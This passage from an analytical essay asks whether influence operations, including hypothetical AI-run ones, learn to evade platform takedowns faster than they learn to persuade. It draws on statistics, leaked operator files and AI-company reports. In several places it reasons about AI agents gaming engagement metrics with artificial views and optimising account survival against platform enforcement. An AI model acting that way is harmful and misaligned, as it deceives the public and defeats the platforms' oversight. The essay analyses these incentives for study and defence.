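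Covert posts also differ from ads because they seem to come from ordinary people, which could make them more convincing. Bail and colleagues thought foreign operators would face extra difficulties, because readers have little reason to trust an anonymous account and it is hard to write persuasively in another language and culture. AI models have since made the language problem much easier. The users behind Fish Food usually wrote prompts in Russian and got back text in English and Spanish.

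### How well professionals guess

Evidence from legitimate politics suggests that operators who cannot measure persuasion may not learn to judge it through experience either. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who work in politics could tell which messages would be most effective. The study used 172 written messages, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and no better than members of the public. Kalla concludes that the people who write such messages have "fairly poor intuitions" about what persuades.

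These professionals have had plenty of practice, but most of their feedback is the kind an operator gets, such as applause, clicks and an occasional election result. Their poor performance suggests that they learn little about persuasion from it. This isn't proof, because even a very good judge would have trouble ranking the messages if their effects differed only slightly.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to predict how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the messages' effects. An operator who was equally optimistic and didn't measure the effects of their own messages would have no reason to lower their expectations.

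Some political campaigns now test their ads instead of relying on intuition. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examines 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested a total of 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Premise 2 therefore describes what an operator sees by default, and an operator willing to pay for surveys could see more.

### Engagement as a substitute

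Most operators can watch engagement instead, which is quicker and cheaper. Online advertisers do something similar when they judge an ad by its clicks rather than the profit it brings in.

View counts can be misleading. The tweet with 150,000 views was one of seven that the Fish Food user generated with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The least successful got 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

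Follower counts seem to explain much of the gap in views, though perhaps not all of it, and six tweets are a small sample. The most-viewed tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed one, and its account had roughly 700 times as many followers. The rest of the gap might be due to the wording, the timing or a lucky retweet, but nobody can separate these effects because each text appeared only once, on one account.

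An AI agent that used views to score its writing would copy the style of the first tweet and drop the style of the last, even though both came from the same prompt. It would do better to learn that large accounts are valuable. A large following usually takes time to build, so an agent that valued large accounts would have another reason to avoid suspensions.

Operators can also fake engagement. In the same report, OpenAI describes "Trolling Stone", an operation about a court case in Argentina. Its instructions were for each fake account to post 20 times a day, but typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI thinks the activity was meant to look like engagement rather than attract it. The operation did better with regional news outlets, which appear to have published some of its articles, but the operators could not have learned that from Facebook likes.

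OpenAI found four Telegram posts, on four accounts, that matched texts from the Fish Food operation. Two of them quoted the other two. Anyone counting quotations would have recorded two reactions, but the operation had written both. An operator who controls all the fake accounts can subtract their activity from the total. This is harder if a contractor has bought likes to impress a client, and the prices Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid show how cheaply a contractor could do it.

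Even genuine engagement may not indicate persuasion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a paper on AI-written political arguments, summarises earlier research which found that messages people view favourably are often more persuasive, but that getting people to like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. A favourable rating in a study is not quite the same as a like on X, which people may give out of loyalty or because a post is funny.

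Bail and colleagues measured both engagement and attitudes in the same people. About 11 percent of their respondents had directly engaged with the Russian accounts, for example by liking or retweeting a post. In a separate analysis that counted only this kind of contact, the researchers found no significant shift towards more extreme ideology, and the estimates leaned slightly the other way. Their five-point scale could easily miss a change of opinion on a single issue. Still, the agency would have seen these likes and retweets as successes, even though they came with no visible change in ideology.

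One likely reason is that the people who react are often those who already agree. In the same study, the best predictor of interacting with the Russian accounts was how one-sided a person's political feed already was, followed by interest in politics and time spent on Twitter. An agent that kept whatever earned the most likes would learn to please this group. That might help it mobilise them, for instance to attend a rally, but it could make the posts less convincing to undecided readers.

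## How much can be learned from each signal

An operator who changes part of an operation and watches what happens is running an experiment, usually a rough one. A standard statistical formula gives how large an experiment must be to produce a meaningful result. It applies to both account suspensions and changed minds, so it can show how much easier it is to learn from one than from the other.

### How large a test has to be

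Suppose an operator splits some accounts at random into two equal groups, runs the groups differently, and counts how many accounts in each group the platform suspends within a week. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives this formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *n* is the number of accounts, or people, needed in each group.
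- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true proportions in the two groups, here the shares of accounts suspended.
- *a* depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. At 5 percent significance, a comparison of two equally good practices wrongly finds a difference one time in twenty, and *a* is 1.96.
- *b* depends on how often the operator wants to catch a real difference. At 80 percent power, the test catches it four times in five, and *b* is 0.84.

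Suppose one practice lowers the weekly suspension rate from 50 percent to 40 percent. The first term is 2.8 squared, or 7.84. The term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. So *n* is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, which rounds up to 385 accounts per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 388, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

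If a message instead raises support for a policy from 50 percent to 51 percent, the bracket barely changes, but the squared difference falls to 0.0001. The operator then needs to survey about 39,200 people per group, roughly a hundred times as many.

Both examples are invented, but a one-point rise is large enough to be a fair choice. It equals about 0.02 standard deviations, just under the upper limit of 0.024 that Allcott and colleagues found for the effect of political ads on Trump's favourability among Facebook users.

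Almost all of the gap comes from the size of the change. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so an effect ten times smaller needs a sample a hundred times larger. Detecting a fall in suspensions from 50 to 49 percent would also take about 39,200 accounts per group. Evasion also becomes harder to learn as an operator gets better at it. If the platform suspends only 10 percent of accounts a week, detecting a fall to 8 percent takes about 3,200 accounts per group, even though this is the same one-fifth reduction as before.

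Operators could adopt whichever practice did better in a small trial, without meeting the standards of medical research. With 50 accounts per group, a practice that cuts suspensions from 50 to 40 percent would come out ahead about 84 percent of the time. With 50 survey respondents per group, a message that raises support by one percentage point would come out ahead about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. To reach 84 percent, the operator would need about 5,000 respondents per group. Lower standards allow smaller samples in both tests, but the persuasion test still needs about a hundred times as many subjects.

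The costs differ even more than the sample sizes. At the prices Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, 770 basic accounts would cost between about €8 and €540, not counting the work of running them. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) uses $5 per completed survey as an example. At that price, surveying both groups about the policy would cost roughly $390,000.

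### People who never see the message

The survey figure applies only if everyone in one group sees the message. If only a tenth do, a one-point effect on those people raises support in the whole group by only a tenth of a point. The required sample grows a hundredfold, to about 3.9 million people per group.

Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon work through a similar case, in which canvassers knock on doors but reach only a fifth of the people on their list. A five-point effect on those who answer becomes a one-point difference between the groups, and the researchers need about 80,000 survey responses in total. If the canvassers could reach everyone, 3,200 would be enough.

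A low contact rate increases the required sample less when researchers can tell who received the message. Canvassers can visit both the treatment and control groups, talking to one about the policy and to the other about something unrelated, such as recycling. Researchers then compare only the people who opened the door. If a tenth of people answer, canvassers must try to reach ten times as many people instead of a hundred times as many, and the number of surveys stays the same. An operator posting on social media usually can't do this, because a view count doesn't identify the viewers.

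### When the advantage disappears

The figure of 385 accounts can overstate the amount of evidence because it counts each account separately, and fifty suspensions that follow from one discovery are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

Researchers who assign whole classrooms or hospitals to a treatment face the same problem. They multiply the sample size by a "design effect", for which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives this formula:

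design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of accounts in each linked group, and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. *r* is 0 if one account's suspension doesn't help predict what happens to the others, and 1 if the platform always suspends either the whole group or none of it. The formula assumes that the operator runs all the accounts in a linked group in the same way. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that it also works for yes-or-no outcomes if the groups are all the same size.

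With linked groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the operator needs about 9,800 accounts on each side of the comparison instead of 385. Adding more separate groups would help much more than making each group bigger, because at this correlation a group of 50 or 500 accounts provides only about as much information as two independent accounts.

A correlation of 0.5 is high by the standards of other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations of this kind between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20 the operator would need about 4,150 accounts on each side. But pupils in a class don't all work from the same instructions, as the fake accounts do, so the correlation among the accounts could well be higher.

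The operator can make surveys much more efficient by questioning the same people before and after the message, because their earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon show that the required sample shrinks by the share of the variance that the earlier answers explain. If that share is 75 percent, the operator needs about 9,800 respondents per group instead of 39,200. Under these assumptions, suspensions have no advantage over surveys.

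Explaining 75 percent of the variance is possible but difficult. In a study of attitudes to abortion, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon found that a combined score from several questions explained 81 percent, compared with about 25 percent for a typical single question. At 25 percent, the operator would still need about 29,400 people per group.

Asking people the same question twice can also distort their answers, since they may try to be consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by repeating six well-known experiments with 13,163 American adults. Effects were slightly smaller when people had answered the same question beforehand. They still recommend asking twice for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the distortion.

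| Change to detect | Conditions | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly suspensions fall from 50% to 40% | Accounts are independent | 385 accounts |
| Weekly suspensions fall from 50% to 40% | Linked groups of 50, correlation 0.5 | About 9,800 accounts |
| Weekly suspensions fall from 10% to 8% | Accounts are independent | About 3,200 accounts |
| Support rises from 50% to 51% | Everyone sees the message, one survey | About 39,200 people |
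| Support rises from 50% to 51% | Everyone sees the message, surveys before and after | About 9,800 people |
| Support rises by one point among those who see the message | A tenth see it, one survey | About 3.9 million people |

Low reach would restore much of the gap. If only a tenth of people saw the message and the operator couldn't tell which, even the before-and-after survey would need about 980,000 people per group. The test of suspensions would need about 19,000 accounts per group, even if accounts were linked in sets of 50 that were always suspended or spared together. An operator therefore usually learns more from takedowns than from surveys, but how much more depends on how many unconnected accounts it has and how well it can follow its audience.

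Many operations are also too small to run even the easiest of these tests, including the network of 10 Facebook and 4 Instagram accounts that Meta removed in 2026. The Istanbul firm with about a thousand fake X accounts had enough for two groups of 385, provided the accounts were not closely linked.

### Working out which action mattered

So far, we have assumed that the operator tests one planned change at a time. In practice, operators change many things and then see a single result, so they also face the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each change contributed to that result.

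Credit assignment, or working out which actions led to an outcome, is a central problem in reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it is hard when actions have little influence, because the outcome is much the same whatever the learner does. Persuasion seems to present this difficulty, since one operation's posts are a small part of what a voter sees.

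Survival is hard to learn from for a different reason. If many ways of behaving lead to the same good outcome, the learner cannot tell from the outcome which features of the behaviour were necessary. Pignatelli and colleagues add that common learning methods stop exploring once they have found a few approaches that work, which can leave the learner with a narrow range of behaviour that works poorly when conditions change. An operator whose accounts survive might likewise stop experimenting and be unprepared when the platform changes its methods.

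*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. AI agents commonly take between 10 and more than 100 turns to finish a task, and often learn only at the end whether they succeeded. The simplest training methods then give every turn the same share of the credit or blame. If an agent fails because of a mistake on its third turn, the dozens of good decisions it made afterwards receive the same penalty as the mistake.

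The cleanest way to tell what an action did is to go back to the moment before it, try something else, and compare the results. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but an operator can't do it on a real platform. Zhang proves that without such a replay or strong assumptions, a record of actions and results may not even show whether an action helped or hurt.

To see why, suppose an agent happens to send one message only to readers who are worried about prices and another only to readers who are not, and has no record of who was worried. Every reader is persuaded. The first message might persuade anyone while the second works only on readers without worries, or the second might persuade anyone while the first works only on worried readers. The agent's records would be identical in both cases, so studying them for longer would not help. Choosing between the messages at random would help,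 because the choice would no longer depend on the readers' worries.

### What delay costs

A late result is harder to trace to its cause, because the learner has done many other things by then. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most methods give more credit to recent actions, so they can reward whatever came just before the result even if an early decision caused it.

Waiting for survey results also limits how often an operator can adjust. An operator who reviews suspensions weekly can revise a plan 52 times a year, while one who waits two months for each survey can revise it only six times.

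Theorists measure slow learning by "regret", which is how much worse a learner did than if it had used the best option from the start. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds to regret in a stable setting, where each option's results vary by chance around a fixed average, and multiplies it in an adversarial setting, where an opponent can change the results to thwart the learner.

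*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) shows that in a stable setting, the extra regret from delays depends on how many results the learner is still waiting for and doesn't keep growing over time. In an adversarial setting, it does keep growing, and the best achievable total regret is roughly √(*TK*) + √*D*, where *T* is the number of decisions, *K* is the number of options and *D* is the sum of all the delays. If every result arrives four rounds late, *D* is about 4*T*, so the second term rises as the learner makes more decisions.

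A platform that updates its detection in response to operators is closer to the adversarial setting, although the theory allows for a far more hostile opponent than any real platform. Public opinion shifts with the news, but not in order to defeat the operator. An operator could therefore take months to learn what persuades people, but that knowledge could remain useful for much longer than knowledge of what leads to suspensions.

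### Copying the accounts that survive

An operation can get better at surviving even if nobody works out why any account survived. Suppose an operator runs 200 accounts, 100 each of two kinds, and has not noticed the difference between them. Each week the platform suspends 50 percent of one kind and 40 percent of the other, and the operator copies the survivors until there are 200 accounts again.

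After the first week, 50 accounts of one kind and 60 of the other remain, so the hardier kind makes up 55 percent of the new set. The ratio of hardier accounts to the others grows by a factor of 1.2 each week. After ten weeks, the hardier kind makes up about 86 percent of the accounts, and the overall suspension rate has fallen from 45 percent a week to about 41 percent. This is selection, as in biology, and it happens even if the operator doesn't understand why some accounts last longer.

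Copying the surviving accounts works only if the copies share whatever helped the originals survive and the platform keeps suspending the same kind of account. It also works poorly when survival is mostly luck. If an operator starts with 160 identical accounts and the platform suspends a random half of them each week, about five will be left after five weeks. Those five would probably have something in common, but copying it would not help new accounts survive. Copying also makes accounts more alike, so a platform that finds one may find the others more easily. Their outcomes then become more correlated, and the operator learns less from each suspension.

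Persuasion has no equivalent process, because unpersuasive accounts don't disappear by themselves. The operator would have to identify them and stop copying them. Similarly, a firm that sells influence operations has nothing left to sell if it loses all its accounts, until it replaces them, but a firm that persuades nobody may keep its clients, since they can't see the failure either. Lewis and Rao described a similar lack of selective pressure among advertisers.

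### Moving effort to the measured task

Operators may also put more work into evasion because someone rewards them for it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how a worker divides effort between tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the narrow skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

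Their main model concerns a homeowner and a building contractor, but it can also describe a client who hires a firm to run an influence operation. It would then make these assumptions:

- The firm divides its effort between keeping accounts online and persuading people. Only the total effort matters to its costs, so moving an hour from one task to the other is free.
- The firm will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.
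- The client can measure survival, perhaps with some error, but cannot measure persuasion at all.
- The client pays a fixed fee plus a bonus that depends on measured survival.
- The operation is worthless to the client if the firm puts no effort into persuasion, however many accounts survive.

If the bonus is positive, the firm earns more for every hour it moves from persuasion to survival, without any extra effort. It therefore puts all its effort into survival, and the operation becomes worthless. Without a bonus, the firm has no reason to prefer either task, so it will divide its time as the client asks. Penalising survival would be no better, because the firm would stop working on it and do less work overall. The client therefore does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the firm doesn't mind financial risk.

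In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort moves to the measured task only if the client rewards that task, which a well-informed client would avoid doing. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for mostly fixed pay. An operation organised this way could improve at evasion without neglecting persuasion, though it would still have trouble telling whether the persuasion worked.

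Another limit is that the firm chooses how to divide its effort only once, so the model explains where effort goes but not whether anyone becomes more skilled. The model is also of little use for understanding people who run an operation for a cause and care about persuasion whether or not anyone pays them for it. An AI agent that pursues a score is more like the firm with a bonus than like these people, at least if the score counts survival and leaves out persuasion.

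In a more general version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on one task can make the other easier or harder. If it makes the other easier, the prediction can reverse. For example, suppose *x* units of measured effort and *y* units of unmeasured effort cost the worker *x*²/2 + *y*²/2 + *cxy*. The worker receives a bonus for each unit of *x* and values each unit of *y* at 1 for its own sake. If *c* is 0.5, each task makes the other harder, and raising the bonus from 1 to 1.5 halves the unmeasured effort, from 0.67 to 0.33. If *c* is −0.5, each task makes the other easier, and the same increase raises the unmeasured effort from 2 to 2.33.

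Accounts that survive longer could persuade more people or fewer. A long-lived account can build up followers and a reputation, but one that survives by hardly posting has few chances to persuade anyone.

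## What operators count and report to their superiors

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows how an operation could neglect persuasion if its client rewards something easier to measure, but not what the clients of influence operations reward in practice. The best evidence on that is the operators' own paperwork, some of which has become public through leaks, court cases and the AI companies whose models helped write it.

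### Counting the work

Operators can most easily report how much work they did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Sneer Review", a probably Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write comments for TikTok and X. Its members also used ChatGPT to draft a performance review covering timelines, the platforms they had targeted and account maintenance, which started with logging in to each account and checking its activity. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI does not say who was supposed to read the review or mention anything in it about audience reactions.

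Many more records are available from the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm. It helped run Doppelganger, a campaign that began in 2022 and put invented articles on copies of well-known news sites. In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 of the firm's files. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that the files contain quotas. One project for Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. One of the firm's reports claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024.

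That would be about 280,000 comments a day from a firm with little more than 100 employees, so either bots posted nearly all of them or someone inflated the figure. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, discusses his study of the files in the interview *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He thinks people did the work recorded in the comment logs, because the timing is uneven. Staff usually took a screenshot of a comment right after posting it. The screenshot proved that they had done their job, but they took it too early to show whether anyone had responded.

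The firm's plans for 2026 have since leaked too. *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates into English a file that lists eight projects with monthly targets. For example, a fake think tank is supposed to produce 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts a month. One project also calls for monthly analysis of how messages spread among opinion leaders. None of the targets concerns a change in anyone's views.

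Takedowns hurt operators less under quotas like these. If a manager counts comments as soon as someone posts them, a suspension the next day doesn't reduce the total. The operator has to replace the account, but a basic one may cost only a few cents. An AI agent with the same targets would mainly get better at producing content, and would have reason to get better at evasion only when suspensions slowed it down.

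Managers can also judge staff by whether they follow the political line. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who managed content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator used Claude to score employees' articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and write contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral label. Writers judged this way can do well by pleasing their manager, whether or not listeners believe them.

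### Recording losses and planning for survival

Some operators keep track of suspensions. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user returned with a status report suggesting the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. By the user's count, platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

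This supports premise 1, since the operator had a figure for lost accounts within days. But the operator could also see that the campaign was reaching almost nobody. OpenAI found a YouTube channel that seemed to belong to the campaign, and by late November none of its videos about Takaichi had more than four views. The campaign's most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork, had 108 views. Posts that the platforms had already deleted may have drawn more, though they had little time to.

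The lack of a way to measure persuasion hardly matters for a campaign this obscure. The operator first needs an audience, and view counts quickly show that it doesn't have one. In November, accounts began using a more natural Japanese version of the campaign's main hashtag, so someone was trying to improve the message. OpenAI does not know what prompted the change, and the YouTube video that used the new hashtag did no better.

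The same user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. So the unit counted engagement as well as output, but these figures do not show how many of the shares and comments came from real people.

Other operators planned for their accounts to last. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", which blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In their work reports, they aimed to build credible, lasting accounts, reach more people with attractive content, and anticipate enforcement so that the accounts stayed usable. In a report on Facebook,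 they also proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, alongside paid advertising.

Of these documents, the Facebook report comes closest to describing the kind of learning assumed in the argument about AI-run operations. But it presents survival and reach as goals to pursue together, and does not suggest that evasion alone would improve. OpenAI describes no test results, and it found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The operators may never have run the tests, or may have run them and learned little.

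Documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a more ambitious system. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, an Axios article, reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked files and concluded that GoLaxy uses AI to create content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". The files also indicate that the company has profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the unpublished files. The article describes what the system is supposed to do but gives no figures for accounts lost, audiences reached or opinions changed.

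### Reactions from the operation's own accounts

Operators who report engagement may be reporting activity they generated themselves. For example, the Istanbul firm with about a thousand fake X accounts sold access to its platform, and Anthropic found that it had used Claude to build dashboards showing how many likes and views the fake accounts had generated for each target. The figures for a senior Malaysian official were in the millions, though Anthropic could not verify them. Users could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

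A dashboard like this shows whether the firm has delivered what the client ordered. The client could get all one million views even if no Malaysian voter saw the post. If an AI agent tried to raise the number on the dashboard, the simplest way would be to generate more artificial views.

In the Philippines, a marketing company called Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write comments supporting President Marcos. It also used ChatGPT to produce statistics and sales pitches about the campaign, probably for its client and for future ones. OpenAI reports that views of the campaign's TikTok videos ranged from under 100 to over a million, so the company had some high figures it could present. But none of the comments OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. The company also wanted to flood the comment sections of news posts on Facebook, but it generated several hundred comments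 for one post that received about 23,000 comments.

Engagement figures can mislead anyone who sees only the post, as the Sneer Review operation shows. One of its TikTok videos, which attacked a Pakistani activist, had 199 visible comments. The operation had generated 220 comments for that video, so most of the visible ones were probably its own. Its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and OpenAI could not tell how many were genuine, even though it had seen the operation's prompts.

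### Polls and elections

The Social Design Agency set targets for public opinion. According to Laine and Morozova, one document defined success in Germany as the far-right party Alternative for Germany reaching 20 percent in the polls. Another target was for 55 percent of Germans to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory. The firm had similar targets for France.

These polls measured what people believed, but without a comparison group they could not show whether the firm had changed those beliefs. The firm still took credit when right-wing parties gained seats in the 2024 European elections, calling its social media campaign a "serious success". Its staff apparently did not question their own part in the gains, but in the same document they were more cautious about whether the gains would help Russia. They noted that Giorgia Meloni, Italy's right-wing prime minister, supports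 Ukraine, and that the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen had applauded President Zelensky.

### Silencing critics

Operators who want to silence someone can see their results much more easily. In the "cyber special operations" reports, the user claimed that harassment had led dissidents to lose followers, post less or give up entirely. The user also claimed that false complaints had led X to restrict the account of a critic named Hui Bo. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but could not confirm why. The restriction was what the operator wanted, and the operator could learn of it as quickly as it learned of suspensions of its own accounts.

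A dissident who stops posting out of fear counts as persuaded in the broad sense used here, because their behavior has changed even if their opinions haven't. The operator knows who the target is, can compare their posts before and after the harassment, and may notice silence within days. The cause can still be uncertain, because the same reports describe police pressure offline, including hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Hui Bo and two other targets were also still active on X in late November 2025. Even so, premise 2 is much weaker for harassment than for attempts to shift public opinion.

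In April 2023, US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security over a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group aimed to shape how people around the world saw China's government and leaders. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), prosecutors also accused it of intimidating the government's enemies abroad and undermining the government's critics.

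The supporting affidavit cites internal records. SC Magazine reports that the group worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten officers. It created thousands of fake profiles, but Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics* notes that many of the profiles in the prosecutors' screenshots had no more than about a dozen followers. Accounts that small are nearly useless for shaping world opinion, but they can still frighten someone, because a threat sent directly to its target doesn't need an audience. None of these descriptions of the case mentions the group trying to measure whether it had changed opinions.

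### When exposure counts as success

News coverage often accompanies a takedown, and some operators present that coverage as an achievement. Rid found that in several reports, the Social Design Agency boasted about being exposed before giving any figures for its activity. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the firm's work. The firm also made a promotional video for Russia's presidential administration. The first sentence of the video mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger, which the campaign had acquired by being exposed.

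Rid argues that the firm's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. The firm's engagement figures were unimpressive, but foreign journalists and officials were calling it a serious threat, and those descriptions were excellent marketing. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), who also studied the leaked files in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the firm had used countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

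This habit is older than social media. Rid says that people who ran such operations during the Cold War also overstated how easily they could show an effect, and later admitted doing so to get money and promotions.

Newer files show the same pattern. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) connects them to the Social Design Agency and the presidential administration. The files cover physical provocations as well as online work. One report describes how operatives left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris, and ends with a long list of news articles about it. After vandals damaged hundreds of cars in Germany, a participant sent a news story to Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the presidential administration, with the message "Deutsche Welle is writing about us". Other reports claimed more than 10 million views for a false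 story about Armenia's prime minister and 86 million for one about Ukraine's president, and acknowledged the fact-checks that debunked both stories.

Such coverage shows that an operation attracted attention, which may be all the client wants. According to one leaked message, taking part in more influence campaigns would strengthen Russia's image as a global power. By that standard, a campaign could be worthwhile even if it persuaded nobody and lost all its accounts.

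Press coverage of Doppelganger had helped the firm impress its client, but the 2024 leak embarrassed them both. After the leak, Zakharova demanded to know why people had taken notes at closed meetings about the international project. By June 2025 the staff were disconnecting webcams and microphones on office laptops.

This weakens the step from premise 1 to the conclusion. An operator may know that its accounts are gone and still have little reason to prevent more takedowns. An AI agent that learned from the approval of a client like this might even seek publicity, which would make it easier to catch.

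The table shows who received the information, where that is known.

| Operation | What the operators recorded or planned | Who received it | Evidence on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Timelines, platforms, account upkeep | Not known | None described |
| Cyber special operations | Posts, reactions, lost accounts, effects on critics | Not known, but probably superiors in law enforcement | Only the behaviour of individual critics |
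| Data Center Bandwagon | Long account life, tests of topics and audiences | Not known, but the clients were probably provincial governments | None described |
| Malaysian platform | Likes and views from its own accounts | The firm, and probably its customers | None described |
| Social Design Agency | Output, views, press coverage, polls | Officials in the presidential administration | Polls and election results, with no comparison group |

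### The trouble with evidence from caught operations

These documents come from operations that were caught, so they are a poor guide to how well operators evade detection. Operators who had learned to evade it would be less likely to appear in them.

The lack of persuasion measurements is also hard to interpret, because an operator careful enough to run proper experiments might also avoid pasting the results into an American chatbot. The "cyber special operations" user described teams that ran Chinese AI models on their own equipment, where OpenAI could not see what they wrote. The evidence is better for the Social Design Agency because so many of its files leaked, but the leak may be incomplete. Rid suspects that someone removed information about American targets before passing the files on.

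AI companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in showing that their bans work. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases. It also says it disrupted the LKM network of invented news sites before the network could build an authentic audience. But the sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. The network therefore had at least eleven weeks to find readers, so the ban cannot fully explain why it attracted few.

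OpenAI had a more direct stake in its 2026 report on China, which covered two campaigns. One falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and the other opposed the data centres that AI companies depend on. But OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaigns' success, since it found that neither had gained much genuine engagement.

Operators have an incentive to exaggerate when they write to their superiors or clients, because good results may bring more money. Rid found the Social Design Agency's record-keeping so careless that its claims of credit could not prove anything. Admissions of failure are more believable, because an operator would have had little reason to invent the loss of almost 200 accounts in a few days, or the tiny share of 50,000 posts that attracted much reaction.

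## How operations changed after takedowns, and what it cost them in reach

Losing accounts doesn't by itself make an operator better. Investigators can study what operators learn from takedowns by comparing an operation before and after a platform acted against it, or on a strict platform and a lenient one. They have made both comparisons a few times, usually with much better evidence on how the operators behaved than on whether anyone believed them.

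### Doppelganger on and off Meta's platforms

Doppelganger, a campaign that Russia's Social Design Agency helped run, comes closest to a natural experiment. Its operators worked on several platforms, and Meta had been exposing them since 2022. By early 2024, Meta found that they had largely abandoned some of their tactics on Facebook and Instagram "while still actively deploying them elsewhere online". On Meta's apps they no longer linked to copies of news sites, commented on other people's posts or used the names of their invented news brands. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) quotes a later Meta report that also found many of the changes mainly on Meta's platforms.

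Meta's enforcement is the most likely cause, because a new strategy or a change of staff would probably have affected the campaign on every platform. But Meta made the comparison itself, and it can see activity on its own platforms far better than activity elsewhere. It is also hard to tell whether an operator has learned to avoid a tactic or keeps trying it and getting blocked.

According to CyberScoop, Meta blocked the addresses of the fake news sites, and the operators switched to links that looked more obviously fake, so fewer people clicked on them. From April 2024 the operators stopped sharing either kind of link on Meta's platforms. Facebook users who saw the campaign's posts then had no easy way to reach the fake articles, which were the core of the campaign.

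The operators also experimented with ads. Goldstein describes how, after Meta blocked one, they submitted altered versions. They also tried different combinations of captions and images, some about politics and some about croissants, to see what would get through. A rejected ad is better feedback than a suspended account because it concerns one ad rather than hundreds of posts. But getting an ad approved doesn't teach an operator how to turn Germans against Ukraine. These experiments fit premise 3, that operators improve at what they can measure, although the improvement is hard to find. Dawn (2024) reported that in May 2024 Meta still considered the campaign "crude and largely ineffective" at building real audiences.

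### Operations that came back

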